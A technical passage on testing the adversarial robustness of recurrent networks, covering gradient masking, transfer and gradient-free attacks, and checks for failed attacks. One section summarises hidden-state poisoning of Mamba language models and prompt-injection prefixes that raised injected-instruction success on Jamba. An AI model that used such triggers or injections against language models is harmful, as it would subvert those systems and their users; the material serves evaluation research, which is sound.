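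The results for attacks on every fourth or sixth frame also need careful interpretation, because those attacks came at fixed intervals. A real attacker with the same budget could wait for moments when a small error matters, such as when a balanced pole begins to tip, and could look for changes whose effects last. The agents recovered between badly timed attacks, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than recovery from well-timed ones.

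A better attack would use the agent's world model. The attacker could run it forwards for several steps, add up the predicted rewards, and compute the gradient of that sum with respect to the current frame. The predictions would be imperfect, but the attacker needs them only to choose a perturbation, which can then be tested in the simulator.

### Truncated gradients and reset states

Truncated backpropagation weakens attacks on sequence networks too. Training code often splits a long sequence into chunks and passes the state from one chunk to the next, but cuts the gradient at each boundary.

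Suppose the twenty-step loop produces one answer at the end and the code uses chunks of five steps. The first fifteen inputs then get a gradient of exactly zero, so a sign attack does not change them. The attack shifts the final state by $4.1\epsilon$ instead of $8.8\epsilon$ when $a = 0.9$, and by $6.1\epsilon$ instead of $57\epsilon$ when $a = 1.1$. Truncation weakens an attack most when the state has a long memory, because early changes then have more effect on the final state.

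The fault is harder to notice in a network that produces an output at every step. Each chunk then has its own gradient, so the attack appears to work, but it never changes an early input to affect a late output. ARB4WM's attack is in effect the extreme case, with chunks of one frame. Gradient checkpointing makes such truncation unnecessary.

Test code causes a different error if it resets a state that the deployed network would keep, because the reset erases the effect of earlier perturbations. An attack can also go wrong if it computes all its perturbations from the states of the clean sequence. The earlier perturbations change the network's state, so the gradients used to compute the later ones are no longer accurate.

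Some systems do reset their state. The malware detectors in *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019) split a program's record of system calls into windows of 140 calls, classify each window separately, and flag the program if any window looks malicious. A change in one window cannot affect the next through the network's state, so the attacker must evade detection in every window. However, an inserted call can still change the next window by pushing later calls across the boundary, and a gradient computed within one window does not account for that.

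### How Rosenberg and colleagues tested sequence defences

The attacker in these tests could only add calls, up to 93 per window, because removing one might break the malware. Almost every attack guided by gradients got past the undefended LSTM. The table gives the percentage of altered malware that four of the defences each still caught.

| Defence | Random additions | Black-box | White-box | Adaptive |
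|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence squeezing | 99.1 | 48.6 | 87.0 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble trained on shifted windows | 85.6 | 56.8 | 86.3 | 22.7 |
| Adversarial signatures | 99.8 | 75.4 | 75.4 | 11.7 |
| Adversarial training | 99.1 | 12.4 | 48.3 | 11.2 |

Sequence squeezing, the paper's new method, replaces groups of similar calls with one representative, which cuts the number of kinds of call from 314 to 157. It raises an alarm if this changes the classifier's confidence by more than 0.18. The adaptive attack altered the original and squeezed sequences together, using only calls that squeezing leaves unchanged. It got past the defence 61% of the time, so the abstract's claim that the defence cuts the attack's success to 15% holds only for an attacker who ignores the defence. Even the defence's 38.8% success rate against the adaptive attack may be too high, because Rosenberg and colleagues stopped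 the attack after ten rounds.

The black-box attack beat the white-box one on six of the eleven defences and variants tested, which should not happen if the white-box attack is effective. This is probably because the "white-box" attacker used the gradients of the undefended classifier. For adversarial training, the adaptive attack was the same white-box attack on the retrained classifier, and it cut detection from 48.3% to 11.2%. Testers should therefore specify which model's gradients a white-box attack used.

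### State-space models

State-space models such as Mamba are recurrent networks that some recent language models use in place of attention, the mechanism by which a transformer looks back at earlier words. For one entry of the state, Mamba's update has the form

$$h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t x_t, \qquad a_t = e^{\Delta_t A}, \qquad \Delta_t = \mathrm{softplus}(w \cdot x_t + c)$$

where $A$ is negative and softplus keeps $\Delta_t$ positive, so $a_t$ lies between 0 and 1. The current input thus controls how much of the old state survives. An attacker can look for tokens that make $a_t$ small. If each leaves at most a fifth of the state, six in a row leave less than 0.01% of it.

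In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026) found such tokens by a simple search. After six of them, the state of Mamba's first block was almost the same whether or not any text had come before (cosine similarity 0.997). To test whether the model lost information from earlier text, they gave it prompts that each contained a target abstract, a short trigger phrase, six other abstracts, and true-or-false questions about the target.

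Seven handwritten triggers reduced Mamba's average score from 0.24 to 0.09, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The drop was small in absolute terms because Mamba answered only 61.5% of questions correctly without a trigger, but it was statistically significant for five of the triggers. SmolLM3, a transformer of similar size, stayed at or near 1. A phrase claiming that the text was "permanently kept" lowered Mamba's accuracy by 5.4 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for one claiming that it was deleted, so the effect was not just due to instructions to forget.

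Erasing the first block's state was a poor objective. Most of the triggers that a longer search found using this objective did less damage than the handwritten ones. Triggers that enlarged the output of block 29, in the middle of the network, worked better.

The evidence on hybrids, which combine state-space layers with attention, is weaker. The handwritten triggers had no real effect on Jamba, a large hybrid. One optimised trigger reduced its performance to chance, but that trigger contained a special end-of-text marker and had the same effect on Pythia, a pure transformer. Le Mercier and colleagues put more weight on prompt injection, where a document contains instructions for the model. A prefix combining several tricks raised the success rate of injected instructions from 49% to 74% on Jamba and lowered it from 27% to 17% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama, a transformer. But a fake completion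 alone, the trick that caused most of the damage to Mamba, multiplied the success rate by 1.46 on both. This makes it doubtful that the recurrent state explains Jamba's weakness.

State-space models also forecast numerical series, where an attacker can make small continuous changes. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting* (2026) attacked one such model while keeping the changes below a detector's threshold. The average error on San Francisco traffic rose from 0.012 to 0.069, but on US births it rose only from 379.1 to 380.3. Under a different detector, PGD gave a births error of 379.5, while a second attack, apparently one built without knowledge of the model, gave 922.4, so the small increase on births does not show that the model is robust. On river flows, the error under PGD was 8.89, lower than the 10.62 reported for clean data, which strongly suggests that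 the gradient attack failed.

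## Cross-checking with transferred and gradient-free attacks

Testers often discover that a gradient attack has failed only when they try one that does not use the target's gradient. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* with PixelDefend, the defence whose long cleaning loop makes the gradient vanish. Their version kept 75% accuracy against adversarial images made on the undefended classifier, but the gradient-free attack SPSA cut this to 10%. Athalye and colleagues had reached 9% by approximating the backward pass. The agreement between two such different attacks is stronger evidence than either figure alone, although Uesato and colleagues were able to test only 100 images.

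When a gradient-free attack succeeds, anyone can check the image it found, but a tester learns much less from a failed attack. In *Square Attack*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) ran four gradient-free black-box attacks on one digit classifier with masked gradients, giving each up to 10,000 queries per image. At an L2 limit of 2.5, the classifier kept 94.9% accuracy under SignHunter, 75.8% under SimBA, 32.4% under Bandits and 2.4% under Square. A tester who had cross-checked only with SignHunter would have called an almost defenceless model robust. SignHunter did badly because it searched only the corners of a small box inside the permitted region.

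### Choosing a source model

A transfer attack works only to the extent that the source model and the target make the same mistakes. An ordinary feedforward network is the easiest source to obtain, but it is usually a poor one because it has learned different features and has no loop. Transfer can fail even when the source shares weights with the target. Uesato and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier that had a denoising network in front of it. Adversarial images made on the classifier alone barely reduced accuracy, leaving it at 75%, while PGD through the denoiser and classifier together reduced it to 0%. Similarly, images made on a plain network reduced CNN-F's accuracy far less than the first-pass attack did.

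A better source model differs from the target only in the part that may be making the gradient unreliable. The simplest choice is the same network with feedback turned off, which is the same as the first-pass attack if the first pass gives a usable prediction. Another is the same network run for fewer iterations, perhaps four instead of thirty-two. If the output layer wasn't trained on such early states, the tester can freeze the rest of the network and train a small new output layer on them.

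A trained copy takes more work but allows more changes. The tester can give it smooth gates, a fixed number of solver steps or a shorter loop, and train it to reproduce the target's outputs rather than just the correct labels. Uesato and colleagues note that transfer can be highly effective when the source model has learned to match the target. Even a feedforward copy can then be useful, as Gong and Poellabauer found when they substituted one for a recurrent speech network.

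### From the source to the full model

The tester runs PGD on each source model and continues past the first misclassification, because an image that barely fools the source often fails on the target. Any wrong answer from the target should count as a success, since targeted examples transfer badly. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) cite an earlier attack on a commercial classifier in which only 18% of targeted examples transferred.

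The tester then runs every image through the complete target, with its real iteration count and stopping rule. The tester counts an original image as broken if any source produced a version that fools the target.

The images, including those that failed to transfer, are also useful starting points for a white-box attack on the target. A failed image may still lie outside the plateau where the target's gradient vanished. PGD started from that image can then make progress where PGD started from the clean image, or from a random point near it, could not.

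### Estimating a gradient from outputs

SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, nudges every input value at once in a random direction, then in the opposite direction, and compares the losses:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+\delta v_i) - L(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\, v_i, \qquad v_i \in \{-1, 1\}^d$$

Each draw $v_i$ needs two runs of the model, regardless of the number of input values. Changing each value separately would take 6,144 runs for one CIFAR-10 image. The attacker then uses $\hat g$ in place of the gradient in an ordinary attack step.

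NES, or natural evolution strategies, draws its directions from a normal distribution instead:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl[L(x+\sigma u_i) - L(x-\sigma u_i)\bigr]\, u_i, \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal N(0, I)$$

This estimates the gradient of the average loss over a cloud of inputs around $x$, whose width is $\sigma$.

Both estimates are noisy, so the results depend heavily on the number of draws. On an undefended ImageNet network at a perturbation limit of 2/255, Uesato and colleagues found that SPSA left 29% accuracy with 256 draws per attack step, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. NES gave nearly the same figures. The network was equally fragile in every test, so the 29% was purely the result of using too few draws.

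### How wide to probe

The width of the nudge, $\delta$ or $\sigma$, matters even more for a loop that settles. Take the tanh loop again, with an input of 0.1 and ten iterations, where the exact derivative is about $2 \times 10^{-11}$. A probe with a half-width of 0.15 compares the outputs at 0.25 and −0.05, which are 0.995 and −0.995:

$$\frac{0.995 - (-0.995)}{2 \times 0.15} \approx 6.6$$

With a half-width of 0.05, the probe compares the outputs at 0.15 and 0.05. Both have settled near 0.995, so the estimated slope is about $6 \times 10^{-11}$, or zero in single precision. The narrow probe therefore has the same vanishing gradient it was meant to avoid. Andriushchenko and colleagues list finite-difference attacks among those that gradient masking can defeat.

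Ilyas and colleagues used a very narrow width, $\sigma = 0.001$ with a perturbation limit of $\epsilon = 0.05$, which worked well on an ordinary image classifier. It may work poorly on a recurrent model, because Carlini and colleagues warn that attack settings tuned on existing defences may not suit a new one. I would try widths from a small fraction of $\epsilon$ to several times $\epsilon$.

A wide enough probe can also take much less computation than averaging exact gradients. With $\sigma = 0.1$, NES on the tanh loop and exact gradients averaged over random starting states both estimate a slope of about 4.8. About a third of the NES pairs straddle zero and contribute to the estimate, compared with one exact gradient in 4,500. At $\sigma = 0.03$, the share of useful pairs falls to roughly one in 1,200.

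A probe can also be too wide and respond to inputs the attacker is not allowed to use. With a limit of 0.05, no permitted change flips the tanh loop's output, but a probe with a half-width of 0.15 still gives a slope of 6.6. This can send the search in a useless direction, but it causes no false successes as long as the tester checks the final input.

An image is harder to probe with SPSA than a single number. Suppose the tanh loop starts from the average of 3,072 pixel values, all 0.1. Lowering every value by 0.15 flips the output. SPSA gives each value's change a random sign, so the changes mostly cancel, and a probe with a half-width of 0.15 typically moves the average by only 0.003. To move it by 0.1, the probe would have to be about 37 times as wide. SPSA therefore fails on a model that a sign-based gradient attack breaks in one step. Giving all the pixels in a large block the same sign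 would reduce the cancellation.

### Square's random search

Square does not estimate a gradient at all. Under an L-infinity limit, it begins by adding vertical stripes one pixel wide, each $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random in each colour. It then repeatedly picks a square at a random position, shifts each colour in it by $+2\epsilon$ or $-2\epsilon$, and clips the result to the permitted range. It keeps the new image if the score of the correct class has lost ground to its closest rival:

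$$f_y(x') - \max_{k \ne y} f_k(x')$$

The squares shrink on a fixed schedule. With the standard settings, each one covers 5% of the image at first. On an image 224 pixels wide, they start 50 pixels across and end 3 pixels across.

Every change Square proposes is about as large as the limit allows, so it can flip gates and cross plateaus that smaller changes would miss. Square showed that both white-box attacks had overestimated the robustness of the unconverged equilibrium model.

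Square can stall on loops that settle, so Andriushchenko and colleagues' description of the attack as "not affected by gradient masking" is too strong for these loops. In the example with 3,072 pixels, one square moves the average by at most about 0.015. The output does not change in single precision, so Square keeps no proposals and stays where it started. Real networks rarely have plateaus this flat, but a recurrent network that settles and then passes its state through a saturated softmax could have one nearly as flat.

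### Finding the boundary from labels

HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, introduced, needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that the model already misclassifies, such as the original with a lot of noise mixed in, and works back towards the original:

1. A binary search along the line between the two images finds a point very close to the boundary where the label changes.
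2. The attack tries random directions $u_b$ from that point and records $\phi = 1$ if the label is still wrong and $\phi = -1$ if it is right. The average $\frac{1}{B}\sum_b \phi(x + \delta u_b)\, u_b$ estimates the direction that leads away from the correct class.
3. It moves in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong, and returns to the binary search.

HopSkipJump sets its probe width $\delta$ to the current distance from the original image divided by the number of input dimensions. This width is tiny, but it is enough to change the label because HopSkipJump probes at the decision boundary. A plateau around the clean image therefore does not hinder the attack, and it would succeed on the 3,072-pixel example where SPSA and Square fail.

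The method assumes a fairly smooth decision boundary, which a feedback network with many stable states may not have. If the initial state is random, labels near the boundary also vary from run to run, which can cause errors in the binary search. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs helps, but multiplies the number of queries.

Label-only attacks are also slow on large images, especially when they target a specific class. After 20,000 queries on ImageNet, targeted HopSkipJump had a median L2 distance of 10.95, compared with an average of 0.96 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. It had still not converged after 25,000 queries.

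### Query budgets

The table gives the settings that these papers used. A query is one run of the full model.

| Attack | Output it uses | Probe or change | Budget per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSA | Class scores | $\delta = 0.01$ | 100 attack steps of 8,192 draws, or about 1.6 million queries |
| NES | Class scores | $\sigma = 0.001$ | At most 1 million queries; median 11,550 for targeted attacks on ImageNet |
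| NES, adapted to labels | Labels | Random noise around each probe | Median 2.7 million queries |
| Square | Class scores | $2\epsilon$ over a square | 10,000 queries |
| HopSkipJump | Labels | Shrinks with the distance | 25,000 queries; starts with 100 probes per attack step |

On a recurrent model, every query runs all $T$ iterations, so 1.6 million queries on a 32-iteration network require over 50 million passes through the loop. But these attacks need no backward pass, and the queries within one attack step can run in parallel. The tester can also save a lot of computation by running gradient-free attacks only on images that the white-box attacks did not break, since the model has already failed on the rest.

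Comparing the attacks image by image is useful because SPSA can succeed on fewer images overall than PGD and still break many that PGD missed. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Uesato and colleagues measured 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) reports a similar gap in accuracy, with 64.9% under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. The 0.2% figure is more reassuring than the averages, but only if SPSA works on comparable models, which it did not for Zoran and colleagues.

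### Did more iterations make RAFT robust?

*Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reports a recurrent network's results under both kinds of attack, and the results conflict. The network, RAFT, estimates optical flow, which is how each part of a scene moves between two frames, and refines its estimate over repeated iterations on the same pair of frames. The researchers ran RAFT for 1, 6 or 12 iterations and trained a small decoder on its final features to predict whether an approaching object would hit the viewer. The attacker could change the object's surface texture, a grid of 128 by 128 values.

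Their robustness score is accuracy averaged over a range of perturbation limits, so a perfect score is 1. They also retrained RAFT from scratch on the coarse hexagonal images that their fly model receives. The table shows the scores under 100-step PGD.

| Model and limit | 1 iteration | 6 iterations | 12 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAFT, L2 | 0.625 | 0.657 | 0.766 |
| RAFT, L-infinity | 0.674 | 0.703 | 0.793 |
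| Retrained RAFT, L2 | 0.531 | 0.516 | 0.524 |
| Retrained RAFT, L-infinity | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.632 |

Carlini and Wagner's attack also succeeded less often on the original RAFT as the number of iterations rose. With 12 iterations, no run reached the study's threshold of fooling the model on 80% of frames. But the score under NES barely changed, from 0.784 with 1 iteration to 0.803 with 12. The score under L-infinity textures transferred from other models was also nearly the same with 6 iterations (0.744) as with 12 (0.741). Garcia-Duran and colleagues conclude that recurrence improves robustness to white-box attacks.

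Real robustness could produce this pattern. Extra iterations might remove weaknesses peculiar to RAFT, which only its own gradient can find, but leave those it shares with other models. Transfer attacks would then do as much damage as before, while PGD would do less. Random frame noise and flicker, which involve no gradient, provide some support for a real effect, because twelve iterations also gave the best scores in the family under both. But twelve iterations gave the worst scores under fog and image shaking.

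Real robustness alone is unlikely to explain the L-infinity scores. With twelve iterations, the transferred textures lowered the score to 0.741, while PGD lowered it only to 0.793 under the same limits. PGD missed harmful textures that attacks on other models had found, even though it used the model's weights. With six iterations, PGD was the stronger attack, as is normal, lowering the score to 0.703 compared with 0.744 for transfer. So PGD seems to have been less effective at twelve iterations than at six, as one would expect if the longer loop had made the gradient less useful. Taking the stronger attack in each case reduces the advantage of twelve iterations over six from 0.090 to 0.038, and a better white-box attack could reduce it further.

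The successful Carlini–Wagner attacks weakly support the same conclusion. If extra iterations had pushed the decision boundary away from the inputs, successful attacks should have needed larger changes, but the mean L2 change fell from 4.64 with one iteration to 4.00 with six. The reported spread for the six-iteration figure is zero, so it probably comes from a single run.

The NES results provide almost no evidence either way. The attack used 15 samples per step to estimate a gradient over 16,384 texture values. For a smooth loss, such an estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.03 with the true gradient. A fragile model and a robust one could easily get similar scores under an attack this weak. Garcia-Duran and colleagues also varied $\sigma$ instead of the perturbation limit, so the NES score is not directly comparable with the others.

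A weaker gradient could come from RAFT's public code, which detaches the current motion estimate at the start of every iteration and so stops gradients from flowing back through it. This possibility is easy to check. Detaching makes training more stable, but an attack that leaves it in place gets a gradient that is truncated at more points as the number of iterations increases. If the retrained version also detaches the estimate, this can't be the whole explanation, because that version shows no similar rise.

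The retrained RAFT weakens any general claim about recurrence. Its scores differ by at most 0.02 across the three iteration counts and show no consistent direction. Because it had different training data and coarser input, it does not refute the result for the original RAFT, but it does show that extra iterations alone are not enough to raise the scores. Garcia-Duran and colleagues tested a single trained instance of each architecture, so the rise in the original RAFT comes from one set of network weights and three decoders. Their error bars cover only variation between stimuli and attacks.

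An earlier experiment also suggests that RAFT's robustness does not come from its loop. In *Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021), Schrodi, Saikia and Brox replaced RAFT's frame encoder with that of an older, vulnerable network and kept the iterative refinement. A handcrafted patch in the scene then caused severe errors, although the original RAFT had resisted such patches. They designed the patch by hand, so a masked gradient could not have hidden the weakness.

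The original RAFT is unusually convenient for a better transfer test because the same weights run at all three iteration counts. A tester could make textures with one and six iterations, try them on the twelve-iteration model, and then use them as starting points for PGD. If the score then fell to about 0.70, the apparent benefit of the extra iterations would have come from a weak attack. If it stayed near 0.74 even after the tester restored the detached gradients and gave NES thousands of draws per step, a modest real benefit would be more plausible, at least for this network.

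## Telling a failed attack from a robust model

High accuracy under attack can mean either that the model is robust or that the attack is weak. The easiest way to start telling which is to look for results that a working attack could not produce.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five such results. A tester who has run the cross-checks in the previous section already has most of the data needed to check for them.

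A one-step attack should not outperform an iterative one. PGD can take the same step as FGSM and then improve on it, so if accuracy is lower under FGSM, PGD has probably become stuck. On a recurrent model, the tester runs both attacks with the gradient from the first pass, then runs both again with the end-to-end gradient, and compares the results image by image. A group of images that only FGSM causes the model to misclassify is also a warning sign. This check misses failures caused by a zero gradient, which gives neither attack a direction to move in.

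Black-box attacks should not beat white-box ones, since an attacker who has the weights can always ignore them and run the black-box attack. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) describes how RobustBench, a public ranking of defences, flags an entry when accuracy is lower under the black-box attack Square than under the gradient attacks. For a recurrent model, the comparison should also include images transferred from the same model run for fewer iterations. Averages can hide the problem, so the tester should count the images that only the black-box attacks broke. In the healthy case described earlier, SPSA broke only 0.2% of images that PGD had missed, but a share of several per cent would need an explanation.

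An attacker who can change an input without limit can replace it with one from another class, so an attack should succeed every time. To check this, the tester sets the limit to the full range of the input, at every time step if the input is a sequence, and enlarges the attack's steps to match, since a hundred steps of 2/255 cover only 78% of the brightness range. If the model still classifies any input correctly, the attack is probably failing. A limit of half the range is almost as informative, because it lets an attacker turn every image the same shade of grey. A deterministic model gives all those grey images the same label, so its true robust accuracy at that limit is at most 10% on a balanced test set with ten classes. A higher measurement proves that the attack is missing adversarial examples.

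Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack found none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points for each image. Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, advises a few hundred thousand on about a hundred images, starting with large changes and trying only smaller ones after each success. Even one success where PGD failed is a warning sign that the gradient attack is failing, provided the answer stays wrong when the tester repeats the run. The repeat is needed because a model with a random initial state may make an occasional mistake in 100,000 runs without any attack.

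The tester learns much less when random sampling finds no adversarial example. In the earlier example, a tanh loop starts from the average of 3,072 pixel values, and lowering every value by 0.15 flips the output. Uniform random noise of up to 0.15 per pixel typically moves that average by less than 0.002. The tester should therefore also try applying the same random change to many pixels, or to many steps of a sequence.

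A larger perturbation limit permits every change that a smaller one does, so it should never raise accuracy under attack. The tester attacks at a series of increasing limits until accuracy reaches zero. If accuracy rises along the way or levels off well above zero, the attack may be failing. This check needs independent runs at each limit. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), which tests quantum attention models, carries candidates from smaller limits over to larger ones. That is the right way to report robustness, but the resulting curve cannot slope the wrong way even if the attack is failing. The paper also kept the independent runs, in which the loss rose consistently with the limit in only 35 of 40 cases.

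### Why passing all five is not proof

The five signs detect a failed attack when it performs worse than a weaker one. Gradient masking can weaken PGD yet leave it stronger than FGSM, random search and every black-box attack, so the signs can miss the failure. Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case, yet many later papers treated it as a sufficient test.

Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, found a counterexample in Parametric Noise Injection. This defence adds noise to a network's weights or activations:

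$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha_i\,\eta$$

where $\eta$ is normally distributed noise and training chooses its strength $\alpha_i$. According to Popovic and colleagues, the defence had shown none of the five signs in its designers' own evaluation. They trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without noise in the weights, and attacked it with and without averaging the gradient over 25 noise draws. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 4/255, for the version with one noise strength per channel.

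| Model | Clean | FGSM | FGSM, averaged | PGD | PGD, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 78.1 | 61.7 | not needed | 50.9 | not needed |
| With noise | 82.5 | 72.7 | 60.4 | 60.4 | 42.6 |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seemed to add over 9 points of robust accuracy. With averaging, the noise instead reduced robust accuracy by 8 points. Ordinary PGD had overestimated robust accuracy by at least 18 points, but the first warning sign was absent because PGD still lowered accuracy by 12 points more than FGSM did.

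The noisy model's loss relative to the plain network may be somewhat exaggerated. Popovic and colleagues restarted each attack five times and kept the strongest result, which would have penalised the noisy model if one wrong answer in five counted as a successful attack. This rule can't explain the 18-point gap between the two versions of PGD, because both used the same number of restarts. On a transformer with less noise, averaging lowered accuracy by only 5 points, from 31.1% to 25.9%. The transformer without noise scored 27.2%.

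Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an averaged-gradient attack to the list, but concede that the longer list could still miss some masking. A recurrent model with a random initial state needs to be tested with that attack even if all five signs are absent.

### Following the gradient back through the loop

The next checks examine the gradient directly. With $B_t$ as before for the derivative of $h_t$ with respect to the input, the tester records two numbers at every iteration:

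$$a_t = \left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}\right\|, \qquad b_t = \left\|\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t}\,B_t\right\|$$

The first measures how much gradient reaches the state after iteration $t$, and the second measures how much of that gradient passes directly from the state to the input. One backward pass gives both, and about ten images are enough to start.

A steady decline in $a_t$ towards the early iterations means the loop is shrinking the gradient. If $a_t$ suddenly drops to exactly zero, the usual causes are underflow and a line of code that detaches the state. Repeating the pass in double precision distinguishes the two, because underflow will then start at a much earlier iteration or disappear, while a detached state will still cut the gradient at the same iteration.

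These numbers can also show which output to attack. In the loop $h_{t+1} = \tanh(3h_t)$, with an input of 0.1 and ten iterations, the gradient shrinks about thirtyfold at each iteration from the tenth back to the fourth, shrinks less at the third, and grows at the second and first. The input therefore affects the early outputs most, and an attack on the second output gets a far larger gradient than an attack on the last.

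Limited numerical precision can make an attack fail even on a network without recurrence or feedback. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in two classifiers for voting ballots, and on a third, Auto-PGD's results did not change consistently as the perturbation limit grew. The models often gave probabilities of exactly 1 and 0. The paper traced the failures to floating-point arithmetic, and the attack worked again with a different loss function.

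### Errors in long backward passes

A gradient can have a normal magnitude and still be wrong. The best-documented cases come from diffusion purifiers. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) examined earlier attacks that used gradient checkpointing on these defences and found errors in all of them.

One error came from rounding. A popular solver library stores the current time as a tensor, and checkpointing code that stores it as an ordinary number drifts slightly from the library's value, so the backward pass recomputes each iteration at the wrong time. On a CIFAR-10 image, the resulting gradient error exceeded 90% of the true gradient's length after 30 iterations and reached 100% at 100 iterations, the defence's usual setting. Kassis and colleagues infer that the faulty gradient was nearly at right angles to the true one. A faulty gradient close to zero would give the same figure,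 but it would be no more useful to an attacker.

Another error left out part of the gradient. Some purifiers use the original image to guide the denoising at every iteration, so the input affects the output through each of these steps as well as through the main path. The earlier code computed the gradient only along the main path. The guidance is often itself a gradient, as in Predify, and standard software omits the required second derivatives unless the programmer requests them.

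This omission mattered most for MimicDiffusion, which starts from pure noise and uses the image only as guidance. The MimicDiffusion paper had reported 92.7% robust accuracy. After restoring the missing paths, Kassis and colleagues measured 25.8% when the label was decided by majority vote over 128 purifications, and 2.7% when any wrong answer among the 128 counted as a successful attack. The majority-vote figure is better evidence of a faulty gradient, because the stricter count would lower the accuracy of almost any randomised defence.

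In a third case, the attack ran the loop forwards in small time steps and backwards in steps twice as long, while reusing the states from the forward run. The resulting error in the gradient was about as large as the gradient itself.

When Kassis and colleagues corrected such mistakes and repeated an earlier test, accuracy fell from 56.3% to 30.9% for DiffPure, the standard purifier, and from 41.0% to 10.6% for a guided purifier. Both tests used checkpointing and checked each final image 20 times.

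The tester can catch these errors in a recurrent network by saving every state on the forward pass and comparing it with the state that the backward pass recomputes. Kassis and colleagues require an exact match. Even the GPU's choice of convolution routine caused a relative gradient error of 0.007%, which disappeared when they forced the routine to stay the same. The tester should compare dropout masks, noise draws and solver time steps in the same way. However, code can recompute every state exactly and still miss a path by ignoring one of the places where the input enters.

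An attack that uses an approximate gradient needs its own check. In an earlier test, the guided purifier's accuracy was 75.6% under BPDA, compared with 19.5% under the corrected exact gradient. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) attributes this gap to BPDA's usual assumption that the defense barely changes the image. That is roughly true of blurring or JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers alter even clean images considerably. Measuring the distance between the loop's input and output takes one forward pass and shows whether the approximation is reasonable.

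### Comparing the gradient with finite differences

Finite differences can reveal a missing path because they use only the model's outputs. For a direction $v$ of length one, the tester compares

$$\frac{L(x+\eta v) - L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta} \qquad\text{with}\qquad v^{\top}\nabla_x L(x)$$

*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, reports such a check on ImageNet. It used ten random directions per image, three widths $\eta$ from 0.01 to 0.0001, and the same random draws on both sides. The median gradient length was 1.67, and the mismatch was mostly between 0.001 and 0.01. The paper presents these results as evidence against masking.

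That reading is sound only if the mismatch is measured relative to the slope. An ImageNet image of the usual size has 150,528 values, so a gradient of length 1.67 has a typical slope of only about 0.004 along a random direction. An absolute mismatch of 0.001 to 0.01 would be about as large as the slope, so a gradient of zero would pass the test. It is safer to report the mismatch as a share of the slope and to include the attack's direction among those tested. Double precision also helps, because in single precision, rounding a loss near 1 can shift the estimated slope by $6 \times 10^{-4}$ when $\eta$ is 0.0001.

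A narrow probe can only show whether the gradient is correct. To learn whether it is useful, the tester repeats the comparison with a width close to $\epsilon$. In the earlier example, the loop $h_{t+1} = \tanh(3h_t - x)$ with $h_0 = x = 0.1$ has an exact gradient with the wrong sign. A narrow probe matches that gradient, but a probe with a half-width of 0.15 gives a slope of +6.6.

The true derivative of a spiking network is zero almost everywhere, so a narrow probe should disagree with the surrogate gradient. Only the wide probe is informative for these networks.

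### Loss curves, undefended copies and iteration counts

Carlini recommends starting with 1,000 attack steps and plotting both the loss for single inputs and the success rate over many. The loss should mostly improve from step to step, and if it zigzags, a smaller step size may help. The success rate should level off. Carlini and colleagues suggest a simple check, which is to double the number of steps and confirm that the success rate does not increase. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), for example, extending an attack on web-page images to 180 steps and adding one restart of Auto-PGD lowered one purifier's accuracy by 2.5 points and another's by 15, although the test used only 20 pages.

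A flat loss curve shows that the attack has stopped improving, which can happen because the attack is stuck rather than because the model is robust. The unconverged equilibrium model discussed earlier still had about 80% accuracy after 1,000 attack steps that followed a faulty gradient. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) concludes that loss curves, gradient alignment and the number of steps to failure describe how PGD proceeds, but can mislead when read in isolation. For a recurrent model, the plotted loss should be computed from the output that the deployed model returns, even if the attack uses the gradient of an earlier output.

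Carlini and colleagues also advise attacking a similar model without the defence. Two such copies are useful. The first keeps the feedback loop but has ordinary training. If an attack can't bring this copy's accuracy close to zero, the attack doesn't handle the loop properly. The second keeps the special training but has no feedback loop. If the attack works much better on this copy, the loop is responsible for the difference, but the comparison doesn't show whether the loop adds robustness or only makes the gradient less useful to the attack.

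To find out which, the tester can vary the number of iterations, attack the model afresh at each count, and then test each set of attacked images at all the other counts. *ADBM* (2024) took the first two steps for a diffusion purifier, using exact gradients and two denoising methods. With one method, robust accuracy was 41.4% after one denoising iteration and 41.2% after 100, so the extra iterations made almost no difference. With the other, it rose from 31.3% at five iterations to 45.8% at 100, but clean accuracy also rose, from 68.8% to 90.5%, so much of the gain came from the classifier making fewer mistakes even without an attack.

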